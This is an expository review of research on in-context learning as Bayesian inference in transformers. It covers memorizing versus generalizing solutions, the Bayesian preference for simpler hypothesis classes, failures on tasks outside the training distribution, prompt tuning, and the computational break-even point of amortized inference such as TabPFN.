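Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, dispute the label "non-Bayesian" because the generalizing predictor is also Bayesian, with a different prior. They think the useful question is which assumptions make a network's behavior Bayesian. They propose that a network's forecast is a weighted average of the two predictors' forecasts, and that training gradually changes the weight.

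They tested this in three settings. In the first, a sequence consists of balls drawn with replacement from a hidden urn. The memorizing predictor weighs up the urns used in training, while the generalizing predictor counts the balls of each kind and adds one to each count. The second was linear regression, much as in the earlier study. The third was a classification task in which the network receives a list of labeled items, then a noisy copy of one item, and must predict its label. A network can do this by using a label memorized in training or by finding the matching item in the list.

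If π is the weight on the memorizing predictor, their formula is

ln[π/(1 − π)] = γN^(1−α) ΔL − (ln 2)(K_M^β − K_G^β).

In the first term on the right, which covers loss, N is the amount of training and ΔL is how much higher the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks is than the memorizing predictor's. In the other term, which covers complexity, K_M and K_G are the lengths of the shortest programs that implement the memorizing and generalizing predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate these lengths by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. K_M grows with the number of training tasks because the memorizing predictor has to store them all. Early in training, N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. As N grows, the memorizing predictor's lower loss counts for more and can eventually outweigh its greater complexity.

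The formula has only three free parameters, α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to the forecasts of some checkpoints from 11 training runs, then used the fitted formula to predict other conditions as well. Over many variations in network width, sequence length and problem size, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the networks' regression forecasts, agreed with 92% of their classifications, and achieved a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. These figures alone would be modest evidence, because the two predictors often make similar forecasts on familiar tasks. The calculated weight π provides better evidence. It correlated at 0.98 or more with the networks' measured position between the two predictors, even though the formula was not fitted to those measurements.

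The formula also accounts for something that a fixed threshold does not. With an intermediate number of tasks, networks first generalized and then, with more training, went back to memorizing. Setting the two terms equal gives the time at which this should happen:

N* = [(ln 2)(K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

Adding tasks raises K_M and lowers ΔL, since a larger sample of tasks is more like the whole distribution. Both changes increase the ratio in brackets, and the exponent magnifies the increase. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio would quadruple the time. In the urn setting, the measured times grew faster than the number of tasks, roughly as the formula predicted, though the last two networks took longer than predicted.

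Raventós and colleagues reported that past the threshold, more training only brings the network closer to the generalizing predictor. But Wurgaft and colleagues found that even with many tasks, networks in the urn setting drifted slowly towards memorizing. If adding tasks delays this return to memorizing, any experiment of fixed length would appear to show a threshold, so differences in training length may explain part of the disagreement. Under Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the delay can also become practically endless when ΔL is close to zero.

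I don't think the good fit proves that the network is Bayesian at both levels. Under Bayes' rule, the weight π would change with the current sequence, but in the formula it depends only on the number of tasks and the amount of training. In the two-coin network from before, after a long run from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the memorizing predictor settles at 80% and the generalizing predictor at 90%. If π is 0.3, their weighted average settles at 87%. A learner that also applied Bayes' rule to the choice between predictors would shift its weight to the generalizing one, which fits the run better, and end up at 90%. Wurgaft and colleagues tested their formula only on sequences from training tasks, where this difference hardly matters.

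### Separate circuits for memorizing and generalizing

A weighted average describes the forecasts but doesn't show whether a network contains two predictors. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked inside two-layer transformers to find out. Each of their tasks was a Markov chain over ten symbols, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. They trained each network on a fixed set of chains and compared it with four predictors.

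| | Uses how often each symbol occurs | Uses which symbol follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizing | forecasts from the symbol frequencies in the sequence | forecasts from what followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence |
| Memorizing | identifies the training chain by its symbol frequencies | identifies the training chain by its pairs of neighboring symbols |

Every network began by predicting from symbol frequencies. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then started to identify the training chain, at first from frequencies and later from pairs. Networks trained on more chains switched abruptly to the generalizing predictor that uses pairs, but those trained on up to an estimated 7,000 chains eventually memorized.

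Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by cutting one connection at a time and measuring how much the forecast changed. The generalizing network used an induction head, a well-known circuit in which attention finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads which symbols followed them. This circuit works directly from the sequence and doesn't need a list of chains.

The memorizing network instead encoded each pair of neighboring symbols, averaged the codes over the whole sequence into one vector, and combined that vector with the current symbol to make a forecast. When Gibson and colleagues took the vector from a sequence of one chain and inserted it into a sequence of another, the network forecast according to the first chain. Further analysis suggested that the vector represents the posterior weights of the training chains rather than the pair counts. Such a vector is close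 to a weighted list of candidates, and it appears in the networks that cannot learn a new chain. It is still not evidence that the network saves any search, because the network averages over the whole sequence however few chains remain plausible.

The boundary at 94 chains came from a race between circuits. Near it, some networks developed the induction head early and others never did, even though they trained on identical tasks and differed in their random starting weights. Slowing the learning of the induction head, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the number of chains needed for generalization. Supplying the identity of the chain, which helped the network memorize, raised the number tenfold. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues gives all networks with the same tasks and training the same weight, so it cannot explain why networks with different starting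 weights learned different solutions.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain because Gibson and colleagues had limited training time and extrapolated it from how long the generalizing phase lasted, which grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)² for K chains. They attribute the limit to the memorizing circuit's capacity to store chains. If they are right, a larger network should have a higher limit, which agrees with Wurgaft and colleagues' finding that wider networks memorize more.

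### Which tasks training excludes

Training therefore excludes missing tasks in some networks but not in others. A network trained on few tasks gives the missing ones no usable weight, as the pruning interpretation requires. With enough task diversity, the missing tasks are not excluded, because a network that matches ridge regression learns a new task as quickly as one that appeared thousands of times in training. Where this generalizing phase is temporary, further training brings the exclusion back.

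Training still shapes the prior of a network that generalizes. Raventós and colleagues repeated their experiment with coefficients from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than the normal distribution. Past the threshold, the network approached the best predictor for that distribution instead of ridge regression. It had learned which coefficients are typical without having to eliminate individual tasks from a list. The new tasks all came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the experiment did not test how the network handles tasks from outside it.

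### When every remaining hypothesis fits

Elimination cannot narrow the remaining hypotheses when the data contradict none of them. A Bayesian learner can still prefer some of them, and the two-bit rules show why.

Suppose a coin flip decides between a narrow class of the four rules that ignore the second bit and a broad class of all sixteen rules. A rule is then picked at random from the chosen class. The learner sees the inputs 00, 10, 01 and 11 in that order, and every label is 0.

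| Labels seen | Probability under the narrow class | Probability under the broad class | Odds for the narrow class | Forecast that the next label is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 00, 10 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 to 1 | 75% |
| 00, 10, 01 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2 to 1 | 83% |
| all four | 1/4 | 1/16 | 4 to 1 | – |

Both classes contain "always 0", so the observed labels rule out neither. But the narrow class gives those labels more probability, because it spreads its probability over only four possible sets of labels, while the broad class spreads it over sixteen. Statisticians call this penalty on flexible classes the Bayesian Occam's razor, after the principle of preferring the simplest adequate explanation.

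The penalty follows from the prior alone. In this example, "always 0" can come from either class, so its total prior weight is 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32. "Second bit" can come only from the broad class, so its weight is 1/32. Ordinary reweighting with the sixteen total weights gives exactly the forecasts in the table. A network that favors simple rules may therefore just have learned that they are common.

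### Simple explanations in context

In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested whether transformers show this preference. They trained a network on simple Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends on the last symbol, and complex ones, in which it depends on the last three. Every simple chain is a special case of a complex chain, so data from a simple chain are always consistent with the complex class. The network still predicted the next symbol from the last one alone when given a sequence from a new simple chain, and switched to using the last three when the sequence came from a complex chain.

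For a long sequence of T symbols, the penalty is about ½ log₂ T bits of evidence for each free probability. A chain with V possible symbols, each depending on the previous s, has V^s(V − 1) free probabilities. With V = 3 and T = 300, the penalty is about 25 bits for the simple class (s = 1) and 222 for the complex one (s = 3), so the complex class has more evidence only if it fits the data better by nearly 200 bits. If the chain really is complex, this eventually happens, because the improvement in fit grows in proportion to T and the penalty only in proportion to log T.

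Deora and colleagues found the same preference in noise-free linear regression, where half of the training tasks used all the coefficients and the rest used only the first half. With ten coefficients and seven examples, infinitely many sets of ten coefficients fit perfectly. If a set using only the first five also fits, the network's predictions match that set. This preference is justified because seven labels from a task with ten active coefficients would almost never fit a five-coefficient formula by chance.

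The preference disappeared in networks trained only on complex chains. These networks used the last three symbols even for simple chains, although the simple explanation was available in principle. So the preference came from the mix of training tasks, not from the transformer design. This makes a related result with GPT-4 hard to interpret. When examples fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three bits", GPT-4 usually copied the first bit, but without knowing its training data we cannot tell whether this was due to a penalty on flexible classes or just familiarity.

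Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, argue that the training objective itself favors simple explanations. They start from prequential coding, which compresses data by encoding each observation with a model fitted to the earlier ones. The code's length is the sum of the log losses, the same quantity that next-symbol training minimizes. A model that needs many observations to predict well makes the code longer, so minimizing the length penalizes complexity as well as errors.

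For an exact Bayesian learner, the extra length is at most log₂(1/w), which is 2.7 bits for "always 0" in the example above and 5 bits for "second bit". "Complex" in this argument therefore means improbable under the learned prior. Elmoznino and colleagues begin by using it to mean having a long program, and the two meanings agree only to the extent that the training tasks favor short programs.

Their experiments do show that the objective matters. As a control, they trained networks to output the labels of examples already in the context instead of new ones, with a narrow bottleneck to prevent simple copying. Given 15 noisy points from a line or a cubic curve, the control networks fitted wiggly, high-degree polynomials, while normally trained networks stayed close to the true curve. The difference disappeared with long contexts, as expected, because there is little overfitting when data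 are plentiful.

In-context learning can underfit when there are many examples. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, it did better than an ordinary network trained from scratch on a single task when examples were few, but worse when they were many. The in-context learner has to fit the data in one pass through fixed layers, whereas ordinary training can continue for as long as it helps.

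### Exact tests of the choice between classes

Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) measured the weight that a network gives to each class, which none of the experiments above did. Their paper, *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, extends the earlier tests on hidden matchings, which had used a single known class. In half of their sequences, the hidden matching of 16 symbols was one of the 16 rotations, which add the same number to every symbol and start again from 0 after 15. In the other half, it could be any of the roughly 21 trillion one-to-one matchings.

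One pair is no evidence either way, because some rotation always fits it. A second pair that fits the same rotation raises the odds in favor of a rotation to 15 to 1, a third to 210 to 1, and a fourth to 2,730 to 1. After three pairs, the exact forecast has an entropy of 0.06 bits, compared with 3.7 bits for a learner that considers only arbitrary matchings. A low prior on rotations delays this shift. If they made up only 1% of training, their probability would be 13% after two pairs, 68% after three, and 97% after four.

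A transformer with 2.8 million weights came within 0.12 bits of the exact entropy on average, and its implied probability for a rotation was off by 0.04. A version with 152 million weights reduced the entropy error to 0.005 bits. When a pair contradicted the rotation after several had supported it, the network immediately ruled out the rotation, which is correct when there is no noise.

The success depended on whether the symbols' labels stayed fixed during training. When Dalal and colleagues relabeled the symbols at random for every sequence and listed the new order at the start, the network still learned that outputs do not repeat, but it never learned to recognize rotations. Its entropy error was 1.28 bits, and a network more than 100 times larger barely improved on that. When they kept one random relabeling throughout training, the network could learn the arithmetic, and its error was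 only 0.009 bits.

Relabeling did no harm when recognizing the class required no arithmetic. In one such class, the symbols form pairs that map to each other, so if 3 goes to 9, then 9 goes to 3. The network distinguished these matchings from arbitrary ones almost perfectly, with an error of about 0.01 bits under either labeling. It also distinguished them from matchings made of cycles of three. This second test is less informative about the penalty on flexible classes, because a single well-chosen pair rules out one of the two classes.

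The networks failed completely on slightly harder arithmetic. Dalal and colleagues replaced the rotations with rules of the form ax + b, again with wraparound, and kept the symbols as ordinary numbers. The entropy error was 1.1 bits, and a network nine times larger made no difference. They did not try the gradual training schedule that had helped with rotations, so a better training procedure might succeed.

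These failures complicate the idea of a learned prior in a different way from the threshold experiments, because the networks made forecasts as if the structured class hardly existed, even though it supplied half of the training sequences. A hypothesis can be missing from a network's prior even when training included it, if the network never learned to compute it.

### Several families of sequences

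Feder and Urbanke studied how networks choose between classes in longer and less tidy sequences. They trained transformers on an equal mixture of three families of Markov chains with 64 symbols, without revealing which family each sequence came from. After four symbols, the forecasts of two-layer networks were about 0.02 bits from the exact predictor's, and those of four-layer networks were within 0.003 to 0.005 bits.

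In one of the families, all contexts share base frequencies, so what follows one symbol gives information about what follows the others. In another, they don't. Feder and Urbanke trained separate networks on these two families and looked at their forecasts just after a symbol first appeared. In the family with shared frequencies, the network used the other contexts to improve on a uniform forecast by up to 0.79 bits in the cases they report, close to the exact predictor. The network trained on the other family forecast almost uniformly, which is correct there.

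They also measured how much keeping an unnecessary hypothesis worsens the forecast. In the family with shared frequencies, the order of the symbols is sometimes informative and sometimes not. They compared a normally trained network with one trained on shuffled sequences, which could learn only frequencies. In one setting where order mattered, the normal network gained 0.263 bits on the forecast after 64 symbols, compared with 0.262 for the exact predictor. Where order was irrelevant, both did slightly worse than their frequency-only counterparts, because a learner that allows for a pattern has to give it some probability even when it is absent.

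Here too, a network could miss structure present in every training sequence. In one family, each symbol stood for a pair of independent parts, and the table matching symbols to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer networks did no better than a predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer networks with more training came within about 0.002 bits of the exact predictor. Unlike the relabeled rotations, this structure can be found from the sequence's statistics without arithmetic on the labels, which may be why more layers and longer training helped.

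Feder and Urbanke drew a new source for every training sequence, so their networks never had a fixed set of tasks to memorize. The two expect that networks will no longer match the exact predictor when training data are not fresh draws from a stable family. A direct test would be to train on a mixture in which one family supplies thousands of tasks and another only a handful, since a network might generalize within the first family while memorizing the second.

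## Testing tasks that training never covered

Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with zero prior weight stays at zero, however well it would have predicted the data. If the other hypotheses are all wrong, they still share all the weight, and more data can make the forecasts worse.

Suppose a learner's prior is split evenly between two coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time, but the actual coin lands heads 60% of the time. Fifty typical tosses contain 30 heads and 20 tails, so the odds in favor of the 80% coin reach 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. The learner's forecast of heads rises from 50% to about 80%, and its expected log loss, measured relative to the correct forecast, rises from 0.03 to 0.15 excess bits per toss. In general, the posterior weight moves to whichever hypothesis in the prior's support has the smallest KL divergence from the true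 process.

Whether a network should fail like this depends on what is new about the test.

| What is new | Example | Exact Bayesian predictor |
|---|---|---|
| a task inside the support | a 37% coin, after training on all biases | learns the coin |
| a task outside the support | a 60% coin, after training on the 80% and 20% coins | settles on 80% |
| the form of a familiar task | 1,000 tosses of an 80% coin, after training on runs of 100 | stays at 80% |

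If training removes hypotheses from the prior, a network should never learn the 60% coin. It should learn the 37% coin, just as networks trained on enough regression tasks learned new ones. Removing hypotheses would not explain a failure on the longer run, because the right coin is still in the prior. Such a failure would mean the network learned a function that works only on inputs like those in training.

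### Longer sequences from familiar sources

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tested networks on longer sequences from variable-order Markov sources, in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of the bits just before it. After a 1, for example, the next bit might have a 90% chance of being 1. After a 0, the chance might also depend on the bit before that, and be 20% after 00 and 50% after 10. A branching tree describes these dependencies. There are 677 possible trees with a depth of up to four bits and more than 200 billion with a depth of up to six, and the experiment used sources with depths of up to 24. The context tree weighting (CTW) algorithm computes the exact forecast without listing the trees.

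The researchers trained transformers, LSTMs and three other recurrent designs, each in three sizes, on sequences of 256 bits. On 6,000 new sequences of the same length, larger networks did better within every design. The largest transformer matched CTW's total excess loss, and the largest LSTM came close. In one example sequence they plotted, the transformer's forecasts were almost identical to CTW's.

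At 1,024 bits, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes the LSTMs' decline as fairly gradual and notes that CTW works at any length. It suggests that the transformers failed because of their positional encodings, which mark each symbol's place in the sequence, since training never included positions beyond 256.

Excluded hypotheses can't explain this failure, because the tree that generated the first 256 bits also generated the rest, and more bits should only have made it easier to identify. The large LSTM and the large transformer also made nearly the same forecasts up to 256 bits, so by that measure they had learned nearly the same prior, but they behaved very differently beyond that length. As with hidden Markov models, accuracy within the training length was weak evidence of accuracy beyond it.

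Grau-Moya and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained each network jointly on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or doing arithmetic. The largest transformer was clearly the best at the training length, but the transformers again failed on longer sequences.

### Training on random programs

One way to avoid excluding a task is to draw training tasks from a prior that covers every computable process. Solomonoff's prior does this by giving every program a positive weight. Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to amortize inference under this prior by training networks on the outputs of random programs.

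Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote the programs in BrainPhoque, a minimal language with seven instructions for moving along a memory tape, changing the value there, looping and printing. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. Most random programs print nothing of interest, so the researchers sampled some programs more often than others, which increased the yield of interesting ones 137-fold. They proved that such a computable sampling scheme keeps the prior universal. The main condition is that every finite program retains a positive probability.

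The guarantee holds only in the limit. In practice, the cap on steps removes any output that takes longer to compute, and the limited number of samples leaves out rare programs. Training used at most 64 million sequences, so a program with a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ had about one chance in 17,000 of appearing. The theoretical prior includes that program, but the training data almost certainly do not, so the network can handle it only by generalizing from others.

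No exact Solomonoff forecast was available, so the networks were compared with an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss. The bound was calculated from the prior probability of the program that generated each sequence, after redundant instructions were removed. Every network had a lower loss than this bound without seeing the program. But the bound is loose, because many other programs can print the same output and add to its probability. The result shows that the networks found a lot of structure, but not how close they came to Solomonoff's forecasts.

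The networks' excess loss also grew with the length of the program. A prior that favors short programs would produce this pattern, but longer programs may simply be harder for a network to imitate.

Transfer to other tasks was modest. On the 15 algorithmic tasks, transformers trained on program outputs showed a small gain in accuracy. For the Markov sources, Grau-Moya and colleagues retrained the networks on programs with a two-symbol alphabet, and LSTMs transferred best. The baseline for these sources was a uniform guess, which even a predictor that only counted symbols could beat. All these tasks have programs, so they lie within the support of Solomonoff's prior. The small gains therefore probably reflect low prior weight or limited training rather than exclusion from the prior.

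### Functions from an unfamiliar family

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, tested tasks clearly outside the training distribution. They trained each small GPT-2 transformer on one of three families of functions with 20 inputs: linear functions, weighted sums of squared inputs, and small neural networks with one hidden layer. Then they gave each transformer examples from all three.

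Each transformer reached an error near zero on functions from the family it was trained on. On other families, given enough examples, its error approached that of a model from its training family fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. The transformer trained on linear functions therefore behaved as if it were fitting the best linear function, even when the labels came from quadratic functions.

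On squares, no linear function predicts better than always answering zero, because the inputs are symmetric around zero and so uncorrelated with their own squares. A network that applied no consistent method might also end up with a large error, so the shape of the error curve is better evidence than its final level. With exactly 20 examples, a linear function with 20 coefficients can fit every label, but it may need huge coefficients that make its other predictions inaccurate. Transformers trained on linear functions and those trained on squares both showed a peak in error at 20 examples when tested on an unfamiliar family.

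Wang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning selects a function from the pretraining hypothesis space and optimizes it by gradient descent. The error curves support the claim that the function comes from that space, but they don't show that the model uses gradient descent, because another way of fitting the same family of functions could give similar errors.

Increasing the number of different linear functions in training from 1,000 to 1,000,000 did not improve the transformers' performance on squares or small neural networks. The paper presents this as refuting Raventós and colleagues, who found that networks generalize once training includes enough tasks. The two results are compatible, because the earlier study tested networks on new tasks from the training distribution. Training on many tasks can help a network handle new tasks from the same family without leading it to give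 any weight to other families.

A transformer trained on all three families handled new ones by selecting among the three. Wang and colleagues tested it on four new families: square roots, cubes, small networks with a different kind of unit, and sums of a linear and a squared part. On each, its error was close to that of whichever single-family transformer did best. The sums give the strongest evidence, because the transformer had learned both parts separately and could have done better by adding them. It did not combine them, which is consistent with a prior over linear functions and sums of squares, since that prior gives no weight to functions that are partly both.

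For a simplified case in which all the tasks are linear, they calculated how the weights of two groups of training tasks, a and b, change with the examples:

new odds of a to b = old odds × exp(Ψ_inputs + Ψ_errors).

Under mild assumptions, Ψ_errors is positive or zero if group a predicts the labels better. With enough examples, Ψ_inputs is positive or zero if the inputs resemble those that came with group a in training. An ideal predictor can therefore favor a group that fits the labels less well if the inputs resemble the ones that came with that group in training.

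### New labels and new rules

A new task that seems to lie outside the support can be a familiar task in another form. Language models can sort sentences by sentiment when the labels are "foo" and "bar" instead of "positive" and "negative", and researchers have cited this as an example of learning a new task. Wang and colleagues argue that a model can do this by finding an earlier example similar to the new sentence and copying its label.

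Wang and colleagues trained transformers on a task with both steps. A hidden linear function assigned each input to a group, and the network could find each group's label in the earlier examples. Networks trained on a wider range of labels did better with labels they had never seen. But when the researchers replaced the linear function with a sum of squares, a kind of rule that training had not included, the wider range gave no advantage, even though the examples contained the right labels.

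They also tested Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, on a rule it had almost certainly never seen. The rule assigned each word one of ten labels, using a random linear function of the first 30 numbers in the word's internal code. With up to 1,000 examples, accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing, whereas the model did far better when it only had to recall repeated pairs. To show that the task was learnable, they trained a GPT-2 transformer on a version of it, and that model succeeded. But the word codes in that version had 20 numbers, while Llama's have 4,096. Even with 1,000 examples, the task would have been very hard for a learner that did not know which 30 numbers mattered, so the comparison does not show that unfamiliarity caused Llama's failure.

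### Failure inside the support

Researchers can attribute a failure to a task's exclusion from training only if they show that the network succeeds on tasks that training included. In *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) describe a case where a network did not succeed on such tasks. Each regression task, in both training and testing, used one of the same K fixed lists of 20 coefficients. They trained a Set Transformer, which ignores the order of the examples, and Deep Sets, a simpler design that adds up a learned summary of each example.

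| Number of coefficient lists | Set Transformer: squared error | Set Transformer: coverage | Deep Sets: squared error | Deep Sets: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 99.9% | 0.25 | 98.0% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 98.0% | 1.03 | 92.8% |
| 50 | 2.37 | 62.3% | 6.24 | 31.5% |

Coverage is how often a 95% interval contained the true value, so it should be about 95%. With 50 lists, both networks were badly overconfident. Deep Sets also had a larger error than ridge regression (4.8), which treats every task separately.

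The task is easy for an exact Bayesian. The predictions of two lists for a single example typically differ by about 19 units, compared with a noise of 1 unit, so ten examples, the fewest in any task, would almost always identify the right list. Nearly all of the networks' error on these tasks, which were certainly in the prior, was therefore approximation error.

Shreshtth and colleagues also changed the noise but kept the distribution of coefficients the same. They report that amortized inference loses accuracy and stability when the data depart from the training conditions, but the losses in this experiment were mostly small. The Set Transformer's error was 1.72 with normal noise, between 1.54 and 1.73 with skewed noise, and 3.36 with the worst of the multi-peaked noise distributions.

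These figures are less reassuring than they look. When the standard deviation of the normal noise tripled, the Set Transformer's error was 1.56, no higher than before. Noise evidently contributed little to the error at these levels, so the test could reveal little about sensitivity to the noise's shape. The prior also still covers the right coefficients when the noise changes, so a Bayesian learner with the wrong noise model would often still find them, given enough examples.

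### What a prompt can and cannot select

If a network treats a prompt (input placed before the data) as more data, the prompt cannot restore an excluded hypothesis. In their study of prompt tuning, Genewein and colleagues worked out when a prompt can make an ideal Bayesian predictor optimal for a target. A prompt can always do this if the target is a single task with positive prior weight, because a long enough typical sequence from that task concentrates the posterior on it. A prompt generally can't do this if the task has zero prior weight and requires forecasts unlike those of any training task.

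A prompt also usually fails if the target is a mixture of tasks, even when all of them are in the prior. Suppose a predictor trained on coins of every bias must now predict sequences that each come, with equal probability, from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time or one that lands heads 80% of the time. After a prompt of tosses, the posterior over the bias has a single peak, which narrows as the prompt gets longer, so no prompt can produce one peak at 20% and another at 80%. There are exceptions. For example, if the prior contained only these two coins, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave it unchanged.

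Genewein and colleagues tested this with an LSTM and a transformer trained on coins of every bias. They first searched all 64 possible prompts of six tosses for one that would adapt the networks to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, but none worked well enough. Six tosses are too few to settle even an exact predictor's forecast. After one heads in six tosses, it forecasts a 25% chance of heads, and another heads would raise that to 33%.

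Soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that the researchers feed into the network in place of symbols and adjust by gradient descent, worked better. Six of them made both networks optimal for the 20% coin, probably by producing an internal state that would otherwise take many more tosses to reach. Soft prompts also helped with the two-coin mixture, but even 25 of them did not reach the optimum.

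Tuning all the weights did work for both networks, and so did LoRA, which uses fewer resources because it trains only a small correction added to the transformer's weight matrices. But tuning changes the network permanently and can harm its performance on the original tasks, unless someone keeps a copy of the old weights.

The original training covered both coins, so tuning had to remove the coins in between. The experiment therefore doesn't show tuning restoring what training had excluded. Tuning on sequences from a missing task should be able to add that task, since it is more training, but none of these targets required it.

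Soft prompts also brought a transformer with random, untrained weights fairly close to the optimum for the two-coin mixture, though its performance fell quickly after the 50 tosses used for tuning. An untrained network has no learned prior for a prompt to select from, so success with a soft prompt is weak evidence that the task was already in the prior.

### Supplying the prior as context

A mixture of two coins can be described as a single process that picks one of the coins at the start of every segment, although the mixture is not itself a coin. A predictor whose hypotheses include such processes can learn the mixture from a prompt made of many segments. Genewein and colleagues use this idea to show that a prompt could steer Solomonoff's predictor towards any computable distribution. The prompt may have to be very long, and whether a short one would be enough is an open question.

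Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, trained a transformer on prompts that each contained 20 small datasets from related regression tasks, followed by examples of the task to be solved. Each task's eight coefficients came from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean that was the same for all tasks in a prompt but varied between prompts. The network could therefore infer the prior from the 20 datasets, and a user could change the prior without retraining by changing those datasets.

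For comparison, they used a sampling method that was given the correct form of the model and inferred the average from the same datasets. When the average was within the training range of −8 to 8, the transformer's forecasts closely matched the sampler's. They also tested whether the network pooled all the data as if they came from one task. In a version with yes-or-no labels, its forecasts were much closer to those of a predictor given the true prior than to those of one that pooled the data.

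When the average was outside the range, the transformer did better than the sampler if the new task had few examples. The sampler followed Bayes' rule with a prior that gave zero weight to any average above 8. If the true average was 12, its estimate could go no higher than 8, whatever the 20 datasets contained. The transformer had seen only averages within the range, but its forecasts were not limited to that range. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that it extrapolates from the priors it has seen. The transformer's result is direct evidence against strict training-time exclusion, at least for a quantity that varies smoothly.

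The sampler's handicap was also temporary, because it excluded only averages. A normal prior still gives some weight to every coefficient value, so the data can correct it. If a coefficient's true value is 12 and the prior is centered on 8, one example with an input of 1 and this experiment's noise moves the estimate from 8 to 11.2, and five such examples move it to 11.8.

Zhu and colleagues found limits to this extrapolation in another experiment, where they varied how often the prior produced extreme coefficients. A transformer trained on a prior with few extremes still worked when extremes were moderately more common, but failed when they were so common that the distribution had no defined average. The sampler, restricted to the same training priors, failed under nearly the same conditions. Adding priors with more extremes to the training fixed the problem for both.

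Supplying a prior can also make predictions worse. Zhu and colleagues trained networks to predict air temperatures from 2019 climate data, with and without two extra datasets from the same region at other times. When training covered the whole year, the extra datasets improved the average log loss on new data from −2.02 to −2.33 (lower is better, and the loss can be negative for continuous quantities). When training covered only the first half of the year and the test covered the second, the extra datasets worsened the log loss from −0.39 to 7.13 and raised the squared error from 0.007 to 1.254. Testing on the last two weeks of June would not have revealed the problem, because the extra datasets still improved the log loss there, from −1.28 to −2.06.

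## Weighing the cost of training against faster adaptation

A network trained on many tasks may need fewer observations and less computation for a new task than a method that starts each task afresh. Daniel C's claim that an initial investment makes every later search more efficient covers both advantages, but they have different causes.

A better prior reduces the number of observations a learner needs. For example, a learner that knows that only four of the sixteen two-bit rules occur needs two noise-free examples instead of four. A program that checks the four rules one at a time does as well as any network, because exact Bayesian inference benefits from a good prior too. Amortization affects only how much computation each answer takes.

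In the yes-or-no version of the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, learning the prior from related datasets improved accuracy when examples were few, and amortization made inference faster. With five examples of a new task, the network that learned from related datasets forecast almost as well as a predictor that knew the true prior, and better than a network without those datasets. With 20 examples, the second network caught up because the evidence outweighed the prior. A sampling method given the same related datasets also forecast well, so the accuracy did not depend on amortization. With a more complicated prior, the network was orders of magnitude faster than the sampler at similar accuracy, because the sampler needs a long warm-up before it can draw usable samples.

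### The break-even point

Training pays for itself in computation once the savings on later tasks add up to its cost:

number of tasks = training cost / (cost of direct inference − cost of a forward pass).

To use invented numbers, suppose training takes 100 GPU-hours, sampling takes 10 minutes per task on the same GPU, and the network takes one second. The break-even point is 360,000 / (600 − 1), or about 600 tasks. If a better sampler took only 10 seconds, the break-even point would be 40,000 tasks, and if it took less than a second, the network would never make up its training time. Failed training runs count too, so if only one run in ten succeeded, the break-even point would rise from 600 tasks to 6,000. A user who changes the prior and has to retrain must count tasks from zero again.

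The formula assumes that both methods forecast equally well. In practice they rarely do, so the answer depends heavily on the choice of rival.

### What TabPFN costs and saves

TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network trained on synthetic tables, is the best-documented case of amortized inference in everyday use. The latest version listed in Prior Labs' *Changelog* (2026) is 3.5, from September 2026. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) compares it with other methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. These include LightGBM, which builds decision trees, and RealMLP, a neural network trained separately on each dataset. "Tuned" means that the user tries many settings and combines the best resulting models.

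| Method | Seconds to fit 1,000 rows | Seconds to predict 1,000 rows | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1.83 | 0.44 | 1866 |
| TabICLv2, a similar network | 0.66 | 0.13 | 1565 |
| RealMLP, tuned | 2,951 | 12.0 | 1474 |
| LightGBM, tuned | 417 | 2.6 | 1404 |
| LightGBM, default settings | 1.96 | 0.14 | 1178 |

Elo ratings summarize how often each method beats the others, and a 400-point lead means winning about ten comparisons in eleven. By this measure, TabPFN-3.5 is far more accurate than tuned LightGBM, and it is also about 185 times faster.

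The amount of compute used to train TabPFN-3.5 is not public. *TabOmics* (2026), which compares the training budgets of such networks, lists it as "not reported". For the previous version, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) gives more than 8 trillion training tokens, but this number can't be converted directly into GPU time. Based on the table, TabPFN-3.5 saves about 417 seconds compared with tuned LightGBM on a dataset with 1,000 rows to fit and 1,000 to predict, so it takes about 207 such datasets to offset each GPU-day of training.

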